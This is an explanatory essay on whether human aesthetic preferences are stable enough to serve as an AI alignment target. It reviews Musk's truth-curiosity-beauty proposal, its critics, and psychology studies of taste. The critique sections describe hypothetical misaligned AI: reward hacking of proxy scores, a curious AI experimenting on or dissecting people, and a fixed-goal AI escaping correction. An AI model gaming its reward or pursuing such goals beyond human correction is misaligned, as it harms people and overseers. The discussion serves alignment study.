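# Are aesthetic preferences stable enough to serve as an alignment target for AI?

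## What would it mean to align an AI with beauty?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence act as people intend, or as they would want on reflection. Someone has to choose an alignment target, which is what developers build an AI to pursue or respect, such as instructions, preferences, wellbeing or beauty. Developers then have to get the system to adopt that target and check that it has. Beauty is one of the less common candidates. Its best-known advocate is Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, who has named it among the things an advanced AI should care about. The makers of image generators apply a modest commercial version of this idea when they train their systems to produce pictures that people like.

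Whether beauty could serve as an alignment target depends in part on how stable human responses to it are. If people's sense of what is beautiful changes from week to week, or differs from one person to the next, developers have nothing definite to aim at.

### Target, value or proxy

An AI with beauty as its sole target would make the world as beautiful as possible. People would matter to it only to the extent that they were beautiful, made beautiful things, or served as the observers that beauty may require. It might therefore prefer an uninhabited planet of gardens to a city like Florence.

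If beauty is one value among several, the AI's behavior depends largely on how much weight beauty gets. A small weight might only settle ties, so that the AI builds the more beautiful of two bridges with the same cost and capacity, but a large weight could lead it to deprive people of things they need. The AI's behavior also depends on whether it pursues beauty or respects it. To pursue beauty, it could clear a plain meadow and plant a better one, while respecting beauty might mean leaving a fine meadow alone.

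Beauty might also serve as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for flourishing. Flourishing means a human life going well as a whole, including health, relationships, purpose and happiness. It is hard to measure, whereas ratings of how places look are easy to collect. If beautiful surroundings and good lives go together, an AI that made places more beautiful could also improve people's lives. The danger is that it finds a way to increase beauty without improving lives. For example, a city government judged only on how its streets look could repaint the fronts of houses without helping the sick tenants inside.

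### Preference, judgement and value

The word "beauty" also covers three things that can differ. An aesthetic preference is a person's liking for how one thing looks, sounds or reads over another. An aesthetic judgement is a claim that something is beautiful or ugly, which others may dispute. Aesthetic value is whatever makes a thing deserve admiration, if anything does, whether or not people notice it. A man can be fond of a souvenir mug that he calls hideous, and neither his preference nor his judgement need be mistaken.

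The distinction between aesthetic preference and aesthetic value affects what counts as instability. Suppose that most people stop liking Victorian railway stations and that their grandchildren like them again. Preferences have changed twice, but if aesthetic value does not depend on taste, the stations were just as good throughout, and the public was for a while in a poor position to judge them. An AI aimed at aesthetic value would have kept the stations, whereas one aimed at current preference might have demolished them while they were unpopular. But to aim an AI at aesthetic value, its designers would need some way to tell value from liking, and people's likings and judgements are nearly all the data they have.

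### Musk's proposal

Musk first based his plan for AI safety on curiosity, saying at xAI's launch discussion in July 2023 that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (transcript on Readwise). He reasoned that a superintelligence that wanted to understand the universe would want humanity to continue because it would find humanity more interesting than its absence, much as Earth with people on it is more interesting than Mars. Musk preferred this to programming in a morality, partly because of the "Waluigi problem", named after Luigi's evil counterpart in Nintendo's games. The worry is that describing good behaviour to a system also gives it most of a description of the opposite, so a small slip could produce the opposite behaviour.

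By 30 November 2025, Musk had added beauty to the list. In an interview with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that an AI should put the pursuit of truth first and that some appreciation of beauty was important. He then called truth, beauty and curiosity "the three most important things for AI". When Kamath pressed him to explain, Musk argued that an AI that has to believe falsehoods will reason its way to terrible conclusions, like the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which tries to kill the astronauts because its orders conflict. He repeated the comparison with Mars to explain curiosity. He gave beauty only one sentence, saying that it is more ephemeral and harder to describe, "but you know it when you see it".

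In the interview, Musk's curiosity argument compared humanity with a world without it. *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* (2025), Newsio's news report on the interview, instead presents the argument as the claim that humanity is more interesting than machines, which is a far stronger claim.

Musk drew the link to human welfare more firmly on the Moonshots podcast of 6 January 2026. "If AI cares about those three things, it will care about us," he said, according to the transcript from The Singju Post (2026). He said truth would keep the AI sane, curiosity would lead it to foster sentient life, and a sense of beauty would make for "a great future". He described how truth and curiosity would each affect the AI's conduct, but for beauty he named only the happy result. Getting from a sense of beauty to care for people requires another premise, which Musk did not supply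 in his answer. Possible premises, either of which might be true, are that people living well are among the most beautiful things there are, or that an AI with taste would want other creatures with taste around.

Musk's emphasis has since changed. In October 2026 the biographer Walter Isaacson asked him for the most important principle of alignment, and he answered truth and curiosity, according to a Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). In an interview that Tablet magazine released on 1 December, he wanted to instil freedom of action, thought and speech. That interview appears in Chinese in a separate 虎嗅网 article whose headline opens with the same words, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). In it he also praised an idea he had heard years earlier at a conference in Puerto Rico, that an AI should maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. Beauty therefore does not seem to be a fixed part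 of his position. Philosophers such as Alice Helliwell, who questions whether AI should share human aesthetic values, have examined beauty more closely, but the sharpest replies to Musk himself concern curiosity.

### Replies to the plan

In the fullest of these replies, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that a maximally curious AI would be dangerous, and that nobody knows how to build one anyway.

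The danger is that an AI could be interested in people without caring about them. Many scientists find fruit flies fascinating, but their research seldom benefits the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as informative as human happiness, or keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. If it did create a flourishing society, it would eventually learn all it could from it and might then move on, as researchers who built colonies of contented rats went on to other experiments. It might also find more efficient ways to study people, such as dissecting a few thousand and simulating the rest.

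Much of this carries over to beauty. Collectors who loved butterflies pinned them to boards, and people find beauty in ruins and tragedies that nobody would choose to live through. The point about exhausted interest is less certain to carry over, since people go back to the same painting for decades. It would apply fully, though, if Jürgen Schmidhuber is right that aesthetic interest depends on an observer's progress in compressing what it perceives.

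Alexander doubts that developers could reliably build such an AI, because training rewards some behaviour and penalises other behaviour, and many different goals fit the same record of rewards. He imagines a system that passes every test of curiosity, uncovering Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to the moons of Neptune, but whose actual goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could reach that goal most easily by emptying the solar system. Another system might learn to value complexity as information theory defines it, and by that measure random noise is more complex than people. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a superstimulus like this, which the definition ranks above everything else but humans would find very boring. The same could happen with beauty. An AI trained on pleasing pictures may learn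 to value symmetry, strong colour, or whatever first caught the raters' attention.

Alexander also worries about losing the power to change course. People could order an obedient AI to be curious and later order it to stop, but they could not do this with an AI whose final goal is curiosity. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (Zvi Mowshowitz, thezvi, 2026) quotes Musk as saying that he does not expect humans to control anything vastly more intelligent than themselves, so the remaining task is to give it the right values. The main disagreement seems to be over whether a superintelligent AI would obey. If it would, Alexander's approach is clearly safer, because people could correct a bad choice of value after seeing its effects. If it would not, developers who go ahead have to pick some value in advance, and beauty is at least a candidate. Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz also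 quotes, rejects that choice because he thinks an international ban on developing superintelligence is still possible.

Mowshowitz himself objects that Musk compares humanity with rocks, whereas an AI that maximised interest would compare it with everything else it could make from the same matter and energy. Musk replied to one version of this objection by saying that robots would be duller than people because they would all be the same, and Mowshowitz asks why the AI would not make them different. The same problem arises with beauty, because an AI could find humanity more beautiful than rocks and still prefer something else to both.

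Mowshowitz also suspects that Musk thinks of goals as rules of thumb for moving in a good direction, while his critics think of them as quantities that a powerful system will maximize. If goals are understood in Musk's way, a sense of beauty is more like a character trait, and some of the criticism doesn't apply. But a character trait is much weaker than a guarantee that the AI "will care about us".

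Some of the plan survives these objections, and Alexander says he feels deep affection for it. He finds it creepy to program one person's or one culture's morality into an AI, and he fears that copying present-day values into powerful systems would permanently end moral progress. He would welcome an AI whose goals included understanding the universe, as long as that was not the whole strategy. He is less impressed by the Waluigi problem, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism and, in his experience, the training simply made it anti-Nazi. Adding beauty to the AI's values may even help, because one value can rule out the absurd extremes of another. Random noise is complex, but hardly anyone finds it beautiful, so an AI that cared about both beauty and complexity would have some reason not to fill the world with noise.

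Musk objected to programming morality into an AI by asking whose morality it should have, and the same objection applies equally to beauty. If people know beauty when they see it, the standard depends on their judgments and can be no more stable than those judgments are.

### Four senses of stability

Steadiness of this kind has four senses, which a set of ten vases can illustrate.

- Over time in one person: a woman ranks the vases in March and gives the same ranking in September.
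- Between people: her neighbour, who has not seen her answers, ranks them as she did.
- Across cultures and periods: so does a potter on another continent, and so would a viewer from 1750.
- Under optimisation: a designer works out a scoring rule from the rankings, searches through a million possible vases for the highest scores, and people still like the winners.

The first sense limits the next two, since people who contradict themselves from month to month cannot reliably agree with anyone else. Otherwise, a target can be stable in one sense but not another. Someone may love raw concrete for fifty years while their neighbours hate it. Nearly everyone in a town may admire the same cut of trousers in one decade and ridicule it in the next, so that people agree with each other but not across periods. If all people at all times preferred photographs with slightly richer colour, that taste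 would be stable in the first three senses, but a machine that kept adding colour would still end up making the photographs glaring.

How many of the four kinds of stability a target needs depends on its use. An AI that furnishes one person's flat and asks before each purchase needs little agreement between people, while one that shapes cities on several continents for a century needs all four kinds.

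### Reward models and over-optimisation

In ordinary AI development, the counterpart to the designer's scoring rule is a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score another model's outputs. In a common arrangement, people look at two outputs and say which is better. The reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score, and after enough comparisons it can score outputs that nobody has looked at. Developers can then generate many candidates and keep the one with the highest score, or adjust the generating model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Either way, the score is a proxy for the judgements of people, who could never rate millions of outputs themselves, and it inherits whatever was odd about the raters, the examples or the question they answered.

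Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, means raising a proxy score without improving what it was meant to measure, or while making it worse. This can happen even when the proxy is accurate on ordinary cases. Any learned score is too high for some outputs and too low for others, and searching for the highest score favours the overrated ones. A harder search can also move further from the examples that people rated, to outputs whose scores were never checked against human judgement. Alexander's emptied solar system is an extreme imaginary case. A mild one would be a picture that scores higher than any in the training set but that nobody wants to display.

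Image generation is the only area where developers already practise aesthetic alignment at scale. They collect people's ratings of pictures and use them to train an aesthetic predictor, a model that scores images for visual appeal. They can use these scores to choose training images, adjust the generator or pick among its outputs. Their aim is much more modest than Musk's, because they want the generator to make attractive pictures and don't expect this to make it look after humanity. Failures are also easier to catch, because anyone can look at the pictures.

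## Does a person's taste last, and how far do people agree?

Psychologists can measure the first two kinds of stability, steadiness in one person and agreement between people, in a single experiment. A group of people rate a set of pictures, and a week or two later the same people rate them again. If Anna gives a painting six out of seven and Ben gives it two, their tastes may differ, or Ben may have been tired. The second round is essential for distinguishing these possibilities. If both give the same marks again, tiredness is a poor explanation for the difference between them.

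### Separating taste from noise

Anna may have given the painting a six for several reasons. It may be a painting that nearly everyone likes, and shared taste consists of such differences in how much people in general like each picture. Anna may give high marks to everything. The painting may also appeal to her in particular, perhaps because it has the colours of her grandmother's kitchen, and such likings count as private taste if they recur. Whatever does not recur the next week is noise. Researchers estimate how much each of these contributes to the variance of the ratings, which measures how widely they spread.

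Honekopp (2006), in *Once more*, applied this method to faces. In three experiments with varied faces and raters, Honekopp found that private taste affected ratings of attractiveness about as much as shared taste did. Specialists had previously given the impression that people largely share one standard.

Carbon (2023), in *About the Need for a More Adequate Way to Get an Understanding*, puts the average results at a correlation of 0.73 between one person's two sets of ratings and 0.42 between the ratings of two different people. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation at all.) Two people who judge the same faces have only shared taste in common, so shared taste accounts for 0.42 of the variance. One person who judges them twice brings both shared and private taste to each round, so the two together account for 0.73. The rest is subtraction:

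- Private taste: 0.73 − 0.42 = 0.31
- Noise: 1 − 0.73 = 0.27
- Private taste as a share of everything that repeats: 0.31 ÷ 0.73 = 42%

On these figures shared taste is somewhat the stronger, at 58%. But the calculation ignores generosity, because a correlation stays the same if one person's marks are all two points lower. Honekopp therefore proposed two versions of a "beholder index", which is the private share of the variance that repeats. If S is the variance from shared taste, P from private taste and G from differences in generosity, then:

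- b₁ = P ÷ (P + S)
- b₂ = (P + G) ÷ (P + S + G)

The second version can never be lower than the first. Which one to use depends on how we interpret a harsh rater. Someone who gives every face a two may be using the scale oddly or may really find few faces attractive, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

The earlier belief in a common standard rested on misreading a statistic called Cronbach's alpha as a measure of how much individuals agree. Alpha reflects how reliably a group's average rating would repeat. As Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) explain in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, alpha rises as researchers add raters, even if the raters agree with each other no better than before, because individual quirks cancel out in the average. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, for example, average beauty scores from two random halves of the raters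 correlated at 0.976, while individual raters correlated with one another at only 0.40 on average.

### Faces and abstract paintings

*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) used Honekopp's method to compare faces with art. Ninety-five women, most of them psychology students in Vienna, rated 100 abstract artworks for liking and 100 male faces for attractiveness, twice, a week apart. About half followed their own taste, and the others were told to ignore it and rate each picture as people in general would. The table gives the percentage of total variance from each source, leaving out some small session effects.

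| Source of variance | Art, own taste | Art, others' taste | Faces, own taste | Faces, others' taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 15.9 | 17.9 | 44.7 | 50.7 |
| Private taste | 46.5 | 38.2 | 25.7 | 19.2 |
| Generosity | 13.2 | 10.8 | 9.9 | 6.1 |
| Noise | 22.6 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 19.6 |

For women who followed their own taste, the private share was 74% or 79% for the art and 36% or 44% for the faces, depending on the version of the index. Leder and colleagues summarise these figures as about 75% and 40%.

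The women who tried to judge by others' taste were more successful with faces than with art. For faces, shared taste grew both in absolute terms and as a percentage, so they seem to have had some common idea of what people find attractive. For art, the absolute amount of shared variance was almost the same in the two groups (0.46 and 0.45), while private taste shrank and noise grew. The women could put aside part of their own taste, but they had no common standard to replace it with. The two groups' average scores correlated at 0.98 across the faces and only 0.64 across the artworks. The "others" instruction also raised the ratings of both faces and art by about 0.7 to 0.8 of a point on the seven-point scale, so the women apparently thought other people would like the pictures more than they did themselves.

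Asking raters to predict public taste therefore does not avoid the influence of their private taste, at least for abstract art. The evidence is mainly the two correlations. The private share fell by similar amounts for both kinds of picture (nine percentage points for faces and six for art on the first index), and Leder and colleagues did not test the difference because they considered the usual error margins for such estimates misleading.

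The 75% also depends on which artworks people rate. The private share rises when the paintings are very similar, because people have little to agree about, and falls when the set mixes very good paintings with very bad ones. Leder and colleagues tried to avoid the first problem by including both artworks that an earlier group had rated high and artworks it had rated low. However, their raters were all heterosexual women between 19 and 33 with little knowledge of art.

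Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a much larger and older sample. In *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations*, they reanalysed ratings by more than a thousand Australian twins with an average age of 45. Differences between individuals made up 69% of the total variance for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. The analysis excluded anyone whose repeated ratings correlated below 0.5, so these figures describe people with fairly steady tastes. Genes explain little of who likes which picture. Averaged over the three kinds of image, ratings correlated at 0.64 between identical twins, 0.60 between fraternal twins and 0.54 between unrelated people. An identical twin, who usually shared the same childhood home too, is therefore only a slightly better guide to a person's taste than a stranger.

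### How long taste lasts

Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, tested 76 people aged 3 to 99. Each person ranked the eight pictures in each of four sets from least to most favourite, then did so again two weeks later. The sets were painted landscapes, photographs of the same places, painted portraits and photographs of the same sitters. The table shows the average number of places a picture moved, which is easier to read than the published stability score (four minus that average).

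| Group | People | Average places moved |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 3–6 | 13 | 2.06 |
| Ages 7–9 | 9 | 1.20 |
| Ages 11–16 | 11 | 1.32 |
| Undergraduates, 20–22 | 16 | 1.07 |
| Adults, 30 and over | 12 | 1.21 |
| Elderly, average age 74 | 15 | 1.69 |
| Random orderings | – | 2.63 |

Every group's rankings were more stable than chance would produce, but even the undergraduates, the most consistent group, moved each picture by about one place. Pugach and colleagues call this stability rather low, which may be too harsh. When someone likes two portraits almost equally, the two can easily trade places between sessions, and each then counts as having moved one place even though the person's taste has barely changed.

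It is less certain that the stability of taste rises and then falls with age. Pugach and colleagues suggest that steady taste may depend on cognitive control, the ability to adapt one's thinking to the situation, which also peaks in adulthood. But the groups were small, and the elderly participants lived in Vienna while everyone else came from Geneva, New York, so the elderly group's results could reflect place rather than age. Memory could also explain the pattern, because people who remember a ranking can repeat it, and the youngest and oldest groups recognised about 76% of the pictures they had seen, against 94% to 97% for the rest. But earlier experiments found that people with Alzheimer's disease were about as consistent in their rankings as healthy people of the same age, despite remembering the pictures much worse.

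Two weeks is a short test for a target that should last for decades, and the evidence over longer periods is thin. Pugach and colleagues knew of no systematic study, only of incidental results from research on other questions. In one experiment by the psychologist Chris McManus, four adults were rather consistent in their preferences among rectangles over about two years, although the two tests were not quite alike. In a later experiment of his, nine adults judged geometric shapes about five months apart, with correlations of around 0.6 to 0.7. Leder and colleagues found correlations of 0.71 for art and 0.80 for faces after one week. These numbers are barely comparable. If they were comparable, they would suggest that most inconsistency is noise that appears within days, and that taste drifts only slowly after that. Even then, a few people's judgments of rectangles would be a poor guide to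 how anyone's taste in houses or music changes between the ages of 25 and 60.

Carbon argues that a person's taste can look steady in a retest and still be changing with fashion, so gradually that the person doesn't notice until they open an old picture book. A correlation also can't detect a change that affects everything equally. Someone who came to find all paintings duller by the same amount would keep the same order of preference and get a perfect score for consistency.

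### Why people agree more about faces than about buildings

Agreement depends a great deal on what people are judging. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared five kinds of image. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024) recalculated the agreement from the published data and ran a similar experiment with voices, in which 62 listeners in Germany rated 22 Brazilian singers. The table shows how closely one person's ratings correlate with the average of everyone else's. These correlations are higher than those between two individuals because averaging partly cancels out the other raters' quirks.

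| What people rated | Agreement with the other raters |
|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 |
| Natural landscapes | 0.60 |
| Speech addressed to infants | 0.54 |
| Lullabies | 0.51 |
| Opera singing | 0.49 |
| Building interiors | 0.40 |
| Pop singing | 0.40 |
| Building exteriors | 0.38 |
| Speech addressed to adults | 0.36 |
| Artworks | 0.31 |

Vessel and colleagues' raters were about equally consistent with themselves on landscapes and buildings, so noise does not explain why people agree more about landscapes. The gap also appeared in people's behaviour. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018) describes a second task in which people pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourite images on the screen. They again agreed most about faces, then landscapes, and very little about architecture or art.

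Vessel and colleagues explain this by what the objects mean in daily life. Faces and landscapes affect decisions that everyone makes, such as whom to approach and where to stay, so people learn or inherit similar ways of valuing them. Nearly everyone associates gardens with leisure and car parks with errands. A cubist still life has no such shared meaning, so viewers have to rely on their own experience. Leder and colleagues cite evidence that viewers agree more about representational art than about abstract art. This fits the account, since a picture of an orchard gives people more of the same things to think about than a grid of coloured squares does.

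The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Most people spend their days in buildings, which surely matter to them as much as landscapes do, though perhaps not in the same way to everyone. The results for voices also fit the explanation badly. Bruder and colleagues found as much agreement about opera as about lullabies, and less about pop. They had predicted the most agreement for lullabies, as the most universal kind of singing, then for pop and last for opera. They had also expected equal agreement about the two kinds of speech, but found a difference. Even the order of faces and scenery varies between studies, since Bignardi and colleagues found more agreement about scenes than about faces. Some of these discrepancies probably come from the pictures and recordings that each team chose.

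Broad genre labels can exaggerate how much people agree about music, since two people who both say they love metal may want to hear quite different records. In *You don't know a person('s taste) when you only know which genre*, Siebrasse and Wald-Fuhrmann (2023) surveyed 2,086 people in Germany and found four to six patterns of taste among the fans of each of five genres, including metal and classical music.

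People may also share a taste because they have had similar experiences, rather than because of the object itself, as Chamberlain (2022) points out in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*. For example, both adults and four-year-olds look spontaneously at symmetrical patterns, but in one experiment only the adults preferred them. The adults may have acquired the preference by seeing a lot of symmetry. Cross-cultural studies can test how far people still agree when their experiences differ.

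People agree most about faces and landscapes, many of which already exist, and least about buildings and pictures. This makes it harder for an AI to aim at beauty, because it would be making buildings and pictures.

### How exposure changes taste

If taste comes partly from experience, new experience should be able to change it. In 2003 the psychologist James Cutting reported that students tended to prefer the Impressionist paintings that books had reproduced most often. When Cutting repeatedly showed a class the less familiar ones, without discussing them, that preference disappeared. This is an example of the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like things simply because they have encountered them before.

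Familiarity doesn't always make people like a painting more. A decade later, the philosopher Aaron Meskin and colleagues showed students paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages whom critics generally despise. The more often the students saw these paintings, the less they liked them. Their liking for paintings by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais did not decline in the same way. Repeated viewing may help people notice how good or bad a painting is. That would support the idea that there is aesthetic value behind changing preferences, but two painters are weak evidence.

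How much people like a picture also seems to depend on what they do with it. In an experiment from *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, people without art experience at first liked difficult portraits less than easy ones. Their liking for the difficult portraits rose after they had evaluated them repeatedly, but not after a task that only made the portraits familiar. The experiment had only 12 people in each condition. But according to *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, ratings tend to fall when people judge the same images repeatedly in one sitting, and to rise when people first see the images without judging them and rate them afterwards.

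Carbon describes a faster change in how people judged the *Mona Lisa*. A copy from Leonardo's studio, now in the Prado in Madrid, still has the bright colours that are hidden under yellowed varnish in the Louvre's original. People who know the original usually dislike the copy. But after examining the copy for ten minutes, participants gave higher marks for artistic quality to versions that looked more like it, while those who had examined the Louvre version favoured versions closer to the original.

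Repetition has a small effect in an ordinary rating experiment, about 1% of the variance in the twin data, so it does not undermine the retest figures. It could matter much more for a system that supplies the pictures people see every day, because the system would help form the taste it was supposed to follow.

### What an average rating leaves out

Pictures with similar average ratings can divide people very differently. In *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024) collected hundreds of images and picked out two sets of four whose average beauty was between 3.5 and 4 on a seven-point scale. One set contained a bull terrier, a plate of tacos, an abstract painting and a coral reef. People tended to rate these low or high, with few near the average. The other set contained a bookshop, reeds, a farm and a house, which got mostly middling ratings. A decorator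 who relied on averages would treat the bull terrier and the farm as equals, although the terrier would delight some visitors and repel others.

When about 50 new people rated the same eight images, the difference was smaller, as one would expect after picking extreme cases, but it remained. People estimated the average of their own ratings for each set fairly well, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.64 with the actual averages, but their guesses about how much those ratings varied were not reliably related to the actual variation.

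An average can describe a preference that many people do not have. In *Individual Differences in Aesthetic Preferences for Multi-Sensorial Stimulation*, Gao and Soranzo (2020) had 18 students rank small objects that lit up, vibrated or made sounds. Overall the students preferred rough surfaces, but one cluster of eight tended to prefer smooth ones. The sample is too small for the proportions to mean much, but the average of any large collection of ratings could obscure a similar split.

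Leder and colleagues' figures give an idea of how much is lost by using average ratings in place of one person's own. Suppose that someone knew the exact average rating of every abstract artwork among women like those in the experiment. Leaving aside how generously each woman rates overall, this average would correlate with one woman's ratings at about 0.43, the square root of shared taste's part of the variance. Her own ratings from a week earlier would correlate at about 0.71. For faces the gap is much narrower, with roughly 0.71 for the average and 0.80 for earlier ratings. Collecting more raters would make the average more precise, but it could not raise the correlation for abstract art above 0.43. Only information about the woman herself could do so, which is the attraction of models fitted to individual users.

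## How much does taste differ between cultures and periods?

Most psychologists who study taste recruit people who live near a university in a rich country and grew up with many of the same films, songs and shop windows. Researchers need to compare them with people who grew up with something else, who are becoming hard to find, to learn how much of their agreement in taste comes from this shared upbringing.

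### Consonance among the Tsimane'

The preference for consonant chords once seemed a good candidate for a universal taste. Western listeners hear two notes as consonant, or pleasant together, when their frequencies form a simple ratio such as 3:2, and as dissonant when the ratio is more complex. Scientists commonly assumed that this preference was biological, while some composers and scholars of world music thought that Western music had created it.

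*Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception* (McDermott, Schultz and colleagues, 2016) tested the question with the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. By all accounts, the Tsimane' don't use harmony or perform music in groups. The first study included 64 people from a village that had no electricity and could be reached only by canoe. The comparison groups were 26 people from the small Bolivian town of San Borja, 24 from the capital city of La Paz, and 48 Americans, about half of whom had played an instrument for at least two years.

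Participants listened through headphones and said whether they liked or disliked each sound, a little or a lot. The experimenters could not hear the sounds, so they could not influence the answers. The sounds included chords that are consonant by Western standards, such as the perfect fifth and the major triad, and dissonant ones, such as the tritone. One set was synthetic and another used a trained singer's voice.

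The Americans clearly preferred the consonant chords, especially if they played an instrument. The Bolivians from the city and the town had a weaker preference. The Tsimane' rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant.

Indifferent ratings could have other explanations, and McDermott and colleagues checked several:

- **Misunderstanding the task.** The Tsimane' preferred laughter to gasps, about as strongly as the other groups did.
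- **Having no opinion about strange sounds.** Like everyone else, they preferred smooth electronic tones to rough ones. (Roughness is the beating sound that two very close frequencies make when they reach the same ear.)
- **Not hearing the difference.** In a second study, 49 Tsimane' judged whether they were hearing one sound or two, sometimes with only mistuning as a clue. They did worse than Americans but much better than chance, and even the most accurate third were indifferent to dissonance.
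- **Foreign music.** The team recorded two Tsimane' singers, shifted the pitch of some phrases and laid them over others to make harmonies. The 47 American musicians preferred the consonant versions of these unfamiliar songs. The 50 Tsimane' listeners, none of whom owned a radio, did not.

The Tsimane' did have musical preferences. They consistently liked some song excerpts more than others and tended to prefer wide intervals between notes to narrow ones.

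The Tsimane' result is strong evidence that people can lack a preference that seems obvious to Westerners, but weaker evidence about how common this is. The review *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition* reports that Japanese listeners judged consonance much as Westerners did, while Indian listeners did not. *The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise* notes that critics have challenged how far the Tsimane' result generalises, and that differences between cultures do not rule out a shared biological basis for perceiving consonance. The Tsimane' may well hear intervals much as Westerners do, as *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations* proposes, but have no preference among them.

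Roads, electricity and mobile phones have since reached more Tsimane' villages, which allowed a test of whether exposure creates the preference. In *Preferences for consonance are evident in Indigenous Amazonians*, McPherson-McNato, Undurraga and colleagues (2025) scored 107 villagers on their contact with the outside world, based on things like schooling, Spanish, television and Christian hymns. The half with more contact slightly preferred consonant intervals, and the other half had no detectable preference, but the difference between the halves was not statistically significant and accounted for only about 1% of the relevant variance. There is better evidence from 26 Tsimane' who had moved to the town of San Borja and had a stronger preference. People who move to a town may differ from their neighbours in other ways, but exposure to Western-influenced music is a plausible cause. If it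 is the cause, researchers who arrived a few decades later might have found the preference in every village and concluded it was innate.

### Colours, faces and bodies

Colour preferences can differ greatly between cultures. *Color Preferences Are Not Universal* (Taylor, Clifford and Franklin, 2013) compared how 38 Himba adults in rural Namibia and 42 British students rated 24 colours. The two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.35. Noise cannot explain much of this difference, because each group's averages were almost the same when it rated the colours a second time, with correlations of 0.92 for the Himba and 0.95 for the British. The Himba preferred vivid reds, oranges, yellows and greens. They had no special liking for blue, although people in industrialised countries tend to like it and psychologists have sometimes called that preference universal.

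The British and the Himba also seem to have had different reasons for their preferences. The British liked the colours of things they liked, such as clear sky, but the Himba highly rated a vivid yellow-green that reminded them of bad water and dry grass.

Sorokowski, Sorokowska and Witzel (2014), in *Sex differences in color preferences transcend extreme differences in culture and ecology*, objected that the Himba had seen the colours on a computer screen, where bright colours might fascinate anyone who had never seen a screen before. The researchers instead showed a printed wheel of 12 colours to 108 Yali, who live in remote mountain villages in Papua, and 200 Poles, and asked for a favourite. The Poles chose blue most often and the Yali chose red and yellow, and the two groups' choices were nearly unrelated (a correlation of 0.11). But the differences between men and women were almost the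 same in both places (a correlation of 0.93), with women leaning towards red and men towards blue. Both this study and the one by Taylor and colleagues found that favourite colours vary between cultures, but Taylor and colleagues found no common pattern of sex differences. Even among the Poles, only 17.5% chose blue, compared with the 8.3% expected if people chose at random.

Taste in faces varies less. Fiala, Wacewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported social media use does not affect cross-cultural consensus in first impressions*, asked people in seven countries, including Colombia, Vietnam and South Africa, to rate photographs of 195 mostly young Czechs. For men's attractiveness, the estimated correlations between countries were above 0.7. Correlations between two groups from the same country were only about 0.12 higher. These figures compare groups, so individual raters from different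 countries may agree less closely. Frequent users of social media agreed no more across borders than infrequent users, which is some evidence against the idea that Instagram has standardised taste in faces. But all the raters were online, and even the infrequent users have probably seen plenty of films and advertisements.

Preferences about bodies seem easier to change. In *Nutritional status and the influence of TV consumption on female body size*, Jucker, Thornborrow and colleagues (2017) tested 112 people in three neighbouring villages in Nicaragua that differed in television and food supply. They rated photographs of 50 women whose body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by height in metres squared) was known.

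| Village | Television access | Food supply | Hours watched per week | Preferred BMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Better | 15.4 | 25.2 |
| B | Yes | Poorer | 12.2 | 27.0 |
| C | No | Poorer | 3.6 | 29.2 |

Villages B and C had similar diets, so food is a poor explanation for the difference between them. In the statistical analysis, television was a more likely influence than nutrition, although the probability that it had an effect fell from over 95% to 90% when the model included every measured variable. Village C was also poorer than B, and three villages is a small sample. If television was the cause, it worked quickly, since it had reached A only in 2006 and B in 2009. *Influence of aesthetic beauty models on body image in indigenous communities*, a review of research in Latin America, describes a similar shift among the Qom of Argentina, who chose thinner figures in 2019 than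 in 2010, although these were the figures they considered healthy, not necessarily the ones they found beautiful.

### What people seem to share

The dislike of rough sounds is one of the better candidates for a common core, since the Tsimane' shared it with the other groups tested. Preferences for symmetry and curves are also candidates. Pombo and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that people in different cultures prefer symmetrical arrangements of dots to irregular ones, and that people tend to prefer curved contours to angular ones in both abstract patterns and real objects. In 2018 the psychologist Gerardo Gómez-Puerto and colleagues found the preference for curves in Mexico and Ghana as well as Spain.

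Symmetry matters much less in real faces. *Perceived attractiveness of Czech faces across 10 cultures* found no relation between a face's asymmetry and its attractiveness in any of the ten populations, and Fiala and colleagues found an effect of about zero. Ordinary faces may not be lopsided enough for it to matter. Femininity in women's faces is a better candidate for a shared preference. Raters preferred it in nine of those ten populations, all except India, and in all five populations in *Facial attractiveness and preference of sexual dimorphism*. In the five-population study, only the Czech and Colombian raters preferred masculinity in men's faces.

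People can also share a rule and apply it differently. Europeans tend to find average-looking faces more attractive. In 2007 the anthropologist Coren Apicella and colleagues tested this with the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. The Hadza preferred average-looking Hadza faces but not average-looking European ones, presumably because they had seen too few Europeans to know what an average European face looked like.

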